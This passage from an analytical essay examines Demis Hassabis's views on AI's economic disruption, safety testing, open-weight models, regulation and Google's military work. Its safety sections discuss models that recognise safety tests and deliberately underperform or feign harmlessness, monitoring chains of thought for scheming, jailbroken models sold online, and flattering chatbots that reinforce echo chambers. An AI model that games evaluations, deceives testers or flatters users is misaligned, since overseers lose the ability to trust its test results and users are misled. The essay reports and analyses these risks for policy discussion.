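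The remaining obstacles are partly political, which is a problem for Hassabis's larger argument. He told Fry in 2019 that solving society's biggest problems would take an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology. He saw little sign of the first, so he put his hopes in the second. But people have to cooperate to pay for water pipes and maintain them. Better technology can reduce how much cooperation they need, though supplying water would still take quite a lot.

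### The slower route

AlphaFold is also Hassabis's model for how AI might have developed if it had stayed in the laboratory for longer, as he wished. AlphaFold combines transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, with parts designed for proteins. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 episode, he imagined releasing a series of such tools, perhaps including one that cured cancer, while the general systems stayed in the lab.

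The main loss he named was the time to analyse each system and its safety before taking the next step. He counted governments' better understanding of AI as a gain, along with the extra money and public access that came with the race. He also likes the products, and said he had always dreamed of an assistant that would help people in everyday life and protect them from distractions such as social media.

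AlphaFold is only modest evidence that the slower route would have cured cancer. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known protein structures, but cancer is many diseases, and researchers have no comparable collection of cures to train a model on. The plan also depended on other companies either not discovering that chatbots worked at scale or not selling them.

The faster route has meanwhile produced a lot of science. Todd cites a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, published in September 2026 by OpenAI, the company whose chatbot did most to start the rush. Todd also cites hundreds of other important problems that AI had solved by October. So it's hard to argue that the world gave up scientific discoveries for chatbots. Hassabis's regret about losing time to understand each system is more convincing, because more discoveries don't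 make up for that loss.

### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

Hassabis had been reading about the industrial revolution as a guide to what comes next. He told Fry that it brought modern medicine and plentiful food, and that nobody would want to go back. But it took about a century, it put many people out of their old work, and workers had to create unions to restore some balance. He expects the change from AI to be "10 times bigger and 10 times faster", and to take about a decade.

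Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would literally mean a hundred times as much change per year. Hassabis didn't say what he was measuring, so his claim is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

British output per worker grew for decades in the early nineteenth century before ordinary wages caught up, so a transition ten times faster could spare workers a long wait. But the remedies are slow. British unions didn't gain full legal recognition until 1871, and there's no reason to think that parliaments will pass laws ten times faster because technology changes faster. Hassabis wants people to study the earlier disruption so that they can soften the next one in advance.

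Shane Legg was more specific about which workers would be affected first. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), released five days before Hassabis's episode, he suggested that a job that once needed 100 software engineers might need 20 in a few years. His rule of thumb was that advanced AI will be able to do at least some of any job that people can do entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop. Plumbers are safer for now, because robots are behind and will take time to become cheap. Some of the best-paid work, including law and finance, would therefore be at risk early.

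Legg also said that the present system, in which people exchange labour for access to resources, "may not work the same anymore". Fry put this more firmly to Hassabis, quoting Legg as saying it "just won't function the same way". Legg didn't expect the biggest disruptions in the next few years. He thought the economic pie would grow and that the difficulty would be sharing it, but he had no replacement for the present system to offer. When Fry raised the 80 engineers who would no longer be needed, he talked about which kinds of work were safer. "That leaves a lot of people though," she said, and he replied that experts in every field needed to take AGI seriously.

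### Income, votes and purpose

Hassabis tentatively offered a few ideas. He thought universal basic income might be "part of the solution", but said it was only what people can model now. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* quotes the philosopher Juliana Uhuru Bidadanure, who defines universal basic income as cash for everyone, without a means test, high enough for a life free from economic insecurity.

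A basic income would be hard to fund. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. Most of that revenue comes from taxes on people's pay, which would shrink if AI replaced their labour, so more of the money would have to come from profits or publicly owned capital. Quartz doubts that a basic income would redistribute wealth at all. It could leave the ownership of AI companies as concentrated as before, with everyone else dependent on whatever payment voters and governments agreed to.

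The economist Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* shows how many problems a basic income would leave unsolved, though it isn't a reply to Hassabis. Korinek names eight challenges, and income distribution is only part of the first. The others include education and political stability, neither of which a basic income would settle.

Hassabis's colleagues have since studied the economics of AGI in more detail. A month after the interview, Google DeepMind was advertising for a chief AGI economist, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, then assessed eleven policies for feasibility, effects on welfare and people's agency, and how well they would hold up in different futures. They published it through the DeepMind Institute, a platform that Google researchers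 started and whose essays are not Google's official view. A longer Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures and recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax.

Under a negative income tax, the government pays people who earn less than some threshold a share of the difference. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of one half, someone who earned nothing would receive $10,000, and someone who earned $12,000 would receive $4,000. The scheme would stay fairly small if AI took only a few jobs, but if AI took nearly all of them, almost everyone would get the full amount, which would in effect be a basic income. This flexibility is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows how much work AI will replace. It's the most developed of these proposals, but the paper rated the options with an automated method, which can't replace trying them.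 A large version would also face the same funding problem.

Hassabis's other idea, voting with credits, is much less developed. He described a community that receives some money and votes on whether to spend it on a playground or an extra classroom. People who consistently voted for things that turned out to be popular might get more influence in later votes. He said he had heard economist friends brainstorming about this.

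It might help a town spend its budget, but it doesn't give anyone an income. The extra influence could also do harm. A parent whose disabled child needs an unusual facility would lose influence by repeatedly voting for something few others use. Others would learn to vote for what they expected to be popular, whether or not they wanted it. Someone would have to decide how to measure success, and Hassabis didn't suggest how.

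Hassabis had no proposal for the loss of purpose. He pointed out that many people get their purpose from providing for their families, and asked what would happen to it if everyone were better off without having to work. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), who take up the same problem, think governments may have reason to encourage work if it has benefits beyond pay, such as social connections, that people don't fully take into account. In the long run, though, they suspect it would be better to provide those benefits in other ways than to keep people in jobs just to get them.

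Games offer some encouragement. Hassabis told Fry that AlphaGo's success had been "bittersweet", because Go had been a beautiful mystery and solving it changed Go. Yet people still play Go and chess, and care about winning, even though machines can beat them all. Providing for a family is harder to replace, because much of its meaning comes from the family needing it.

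## Safety, open models and international rules

In August 2024 Hassabis told Fry that there were "two cases to worry about" with AI. People or states might misuse it, or they might lose control of it if it goes "off the rails" as it gets closer to AGI. He said the two problems need different solutions, but didn't say which solution suits which problem.

The risk of misuse depends mostly on who has access. A system that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if that user wants to shut down a hospital, so the natural remedies are to vet users, refuse some requests and cut off anyone who abuses the service. Those remedies do little about a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended, because even a well-meaning user could trigger that behavior. Preventing it depends on understanding the system and limiting what it can access. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse.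 For example, publishing a model's weights lets more researchers study how it might go wrong, but it also makes the model available to criminals.

### From brain scans to safe designs

Hassabis already had several remedies in mind in DeepMind's 2019 episode. The company had a project called "virtual brain analytics", which aimed to see which parts of an artificial neural network become active during a task, as neuroscientists do with brain scans. He also hoped for mathematical proofs of how to limit a system, perhaps within a few years. His model for rules was biology, where scientists had spent decades working out with regulators and the public how to handle engineered viruses, embryos and gene editing.

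Artificial networks are easier to study than brains in one respect, since a researcher can record every artificial neuron and rerun a task with one switched off. Working out what the activity means is harder. A proof that a system is safe needs an exact statement of what the system must never do. An engineer can state exactly that a robot arm must stay inside a cage, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harming society.

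Biology is an encouraging precedent. At Asilomar in California in 1975, scientists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and the US government soon made such precautions a condition of its research grants. But AI companies compete with one another using private money, so no funder can impose a similar condition on them.

By August 2024 his proposals had become more practical. He favoured releasing a model in stages, first to testers who try to make it misbehave, then to a small group of users, then to the public. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, above all deception, but also self-replication and acting independently. In the longer term, he expected countries to cooperate on provably safe designs, after which people and nations could have their own AGIs. That plan still depends on the proofs he had hoped for in 2019. It also requires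 that owners can't alter the design, because they could make it unsafe.

Hassabis admitted that nobody yet knows how to contain an AGI. He thought sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and normal security would be enough for the systems that come before it. That now looks optimistic, because *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four companies, including Google, got into real systems during tests of their security skills. Most of them used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords or keys.

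### Why deception comes first

A safety test is meant to show how a model will behave outside the test. It stops working if the model can tell it is being tested and has a reason to look harmless. The model might deliberately do badly at designing a pathogen, or follow its instructions only until the test ends.

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and their test catches 95% of dangerous models without ever failing a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it's dangerous falls to about 0.6%. But if every dangerous model can recognise the test and pass it, the chance stays at 10%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, however thoroughly they covered hacking or biology. This is why Hassabis wanted to test for deception before anything else.

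A model that is good enough at deceiving would also pass the deception test. Testers therefore need evidence that a model can't easily fake, which makes the 2019 idea of looking inside the network more important. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggest a simpler method, monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of scheming. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Monitoring it works only while the text reflects the reasoning that produces the answer, so they want developers to preserve that connection.

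### Releasing models a year late

Hassabis told Fry that openness was almost always good, and that Google had practised it by publishing transformers and AlphaFold. He made an exception for technology that can do serious harm as well as good, including AGI. He said a company can "close the tap off" if a criminal misuses a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has released the weights, "there's no pulling it back". He thought open models were fine in 2024 but would become dangerous in two to four years, or when they could act more independently. As a compromise, he suggested releasing only models about a year behind the frontier, as Google was roughly doing with Gemma.

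A year's delay would give a company time to find out what a model can do, and everyone else time to fix the software flaws it can exploit. It would also delay the benefits of open models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can adapt open models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. A hospital can run one without sending its records to another company, and outside researchers can examine its internal workings, the sort of study Hassabis asked for in 2019. Researchers studying how the most capable systems fail would learn less from a year-old model.

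The plan also works only if other developers wait. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker can download one of these newer models instead of Google's year-old one. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks in one evaluation.

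Hassabis's forecast was for some time between August 2026 and August 2028. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attackers who use AI agents. The agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' models.

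The attacks fit the forecast very well in their timing and use of agents, but less well so far in their severity. The NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The resellers also complicate the comparison between open and closed models, because they sell access to the kind of service that Hassabis said a company could shut off. Lawfare cites a report of a single hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. A company can cut off users like this only after it notices them, but nobody can cut off users of GLM-5.2 at all.

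### Waiting to regulate

In August 2024, Hassabis advised governments to keep regulation light and easy to change. He argued that rules written five years earlier would have missed generative AI, and that in another five years the greatest risks might come from agents. He suggested first extending existing rules in fields such as health and transport, as governments had done for mobile phones and the internet, and testing frontier models in the meantime. Governments could legislate on those models once the risks were clearer, perhaps in a couple of years.

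Zach Stein-Perlman, who took the notes on that episode, found this answer disappointing. Stein-Perlman thought governments could already make laboratories more transparent about dangerous capabilities, start work on "pause buttons" for AI development, and set up a licensing system for large training runs that would survive changes in the technology. Stein-Perlman conceded that Hassabis was no worse on this than anyone else in the industry.

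Stein-Perlman has the stronger argument on transparency, since a duty to report dangerous abilities applies equally well to a chatbot and an agent. Licensing rules are harder to keep current because they need a threshold, such as the computing power used in training, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. But a government can revise the threshold, and by the time it needed to, it would already have staff and procedures.

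According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), a U.S. export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It also counts against his advice to wait, because governments that put off making rules may have to improvise them.

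### CERN for AI and weak institutions

Hassabis told Fry in 2024 that he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the last few years before AGI. CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European states jointly pay for particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. A shared AGI project would bring the best researchers together and remove the pressure to skip safety work to finish first.

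States share CERN easily because particle physics gives none of them much commercial or military advantage. AGI might give its owner a great deal of both, so each member of a joint project would have a reason to keep its best work to itself. The project would also need to start before anyone knew for certain that the final years before AGI had begun, and by Hassabis's own dates they probably have.

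Hassabis sounded less hopeful in the December 2025 episode. He was surprised at how little international discussion there was, and worried that existing institutions were fragmented and "not very influential". He said geopolitical tension made cooperation even harder, and pointed to the difficulty of agreeing on anything about climate change. He hoped that ordinary people would feel AI becoming more powerful through the products they used, and that their concern would reach governments.

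### Will customers reward caution?

Hassabis also expected some help from the market. He told Fry that a business renting an AI agent will want to know what the agent might do and what limits it has, so "cowboy operations" won't get the work.

That's plausible where the customer would suffer from the mistake. A bank has strong reason to avoid an agent that might send money to the wrong account, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on other people. Some customers want fewer safeguards. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces now sell jailbroken models, whose safeguards no longer work.

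Fry asked about people who talk to chatbots so much that they radicalise themselves, and Hassabis agreed that overly flattering systems had created harmful echo chambers. He wanted Gemini to have something like a scientific personality that pushes back in a friendly way, but admitted that people also want support for their ideas. A company that made its chatbot more willing to disagree could therefore lose users to a more flattering competitor.

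By July 2026, when he published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis was asking for public policy to encourage responsibility. He wrote that commercial and geopolitical competition was pushing AI forward faster than people's understanding of it, which suggests that he did not have much confidence in the market.

### The warning accident

In December 2025 Fry asked whether it would take an incident to make everyone pay attention. Hassabis hoped not, but thought rogue states or people building on open models might cause one. If one happened, he hoped it would be "medium-sized" and serve as "a warning shot across the bow to humanity", after which countries might agree on basic standards.

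Nuclear power offers some support for this. The Chernobyl disaster happened in April 1986, and by September states had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. But they didn't adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994. A similar delay of eight years would take up most of the time Hassabis thought was left before AGI. It was also clear where the Chernobyl accident had happened, whereas investigators might not know who was behind an AI-assisted attack. A government that blamed a rival for the attack would be less inclined to sign an agreement with it.

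In May 2026 Hassabis used the same phrase about a real case, Anthropic's Mythos model, whose power had surprised governments and businesses. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as calling the model "probably a good warning shot across the bow". Mythos was a demonstration of ability, not an accident, so it only partly tests his claim. It did shift policy in Washington towards testing models before release.

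The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, it consists of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six American companies, including Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. So the warning led the US government to reach an agreement with American companies, but not with other states.

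### The standards body

In his July essay, which the DeepMind Institute also published, Hassabis makes the proposal he had put off in 2024. He wants the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the SEC, a federal agency.

At first, laboratories would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. The standards body would update them perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of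 2026.

On the podcast, Hassabis also emphasized deception and the need for rules that can change quickly. The compulsory test is new and goes much further than the light approach of 2024, though he said then that legislation might make sense in a couple of years. It is also stricter than the Accord's commitments as Reuters described them, because a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

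The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has called for "preflight testing" of AI since 2023, was delighted. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he wrote that the FINRA model was excellent, provided the body was transparent and independent. A reader replied that transparency would be hard, because companies that knew the tests in advance could train models to recognise them, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. But if the tests were secret, the public would have to trust the testers. Hassabis's plan addresses the risk of cheating but doesn't explain why the public should trust the testers.

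Rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, also praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis had told Fry in 2019 that nobody would listen to DeepMind on ethics unless it was among the technical leaders, and this reception suggests he was right. But every other laboratory can use the same argument to justify continuing to compete.

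A LessWrong post, *demis hassabis on the new coming age*, collects less friendly responses. Eli Tyre asked whether a company could avoid review by using a model only internally, to build more powerful ones. This is a serious gap, since a loss of control could begin inside a laboratory. Nate Soares objected that Hassabis had no plan once a model proved dangerous. That is a little unfair, because a model that failed a compulsory test couldn't go on sale, but the essay doesn't explain who could order a slowdown or punish a company that ignored the order.

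Soares also complained that Hassabis wrote that experts disagree without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Hassabis had been just as vague with Fry in 2024, when he placed himself "in the middle" between people who see no risk and those, like the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who see a lot.

Hassabis's plan is weakest on open models. He told Axios that within 18 months they could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond any government's control. His framework could cover open and foreign models at the frontier, but would exempt anything below it. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, an open model seven months behind might escape testing even though its abilities would have counted as frontier the year before. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would avoid this, but it wouldn't stop a developer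 abroad from posting weights online. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* also expresses doubt that China would heed an American body.

### What became of the military pledge

In 2019 Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind wouldn't do military or surveillance work. At the time, Google's AI principles also ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both exclusions in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

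The Pentagon contract followed in 2026. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over it, says in *demis hassabis on the new coming age* that the contract has no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. More than 250 colleagues had signed Turner's petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose such a deal. Turner also proposed a review body and wrote directly to Hassabis, who told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did nothing with it before Google signed.

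Turner quotes Hassabis as insisting that "nothing's changed about our principles". The commitment he described to Fry covered military work in general, so that commitment has changed, though his private convictions may not have. In 2018 he and DeepMind also signed a narrower pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Whether Google has broken that pledge depends on what the Pentagon does with the models. If Turner's account of the contract is right, Google has given up its best means of preventing the Pentagon from using them for such weapons.

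Google may have left Hassabis little choice. Andreas Kirsch, who works at Google DeepMind, says in the same post that an independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of the 2014 sale to Google. He says the board met once, informally, before Google effectively abandoned it. Kirsch says Hassabis then decided to rely on building trust within Google, and quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." Hassabis now proposes a governance structure, in the form of a standards body, but it wouldn't restore the pledge. It would test what models can do, and he sets no limits in his essay on what a government may do with them.
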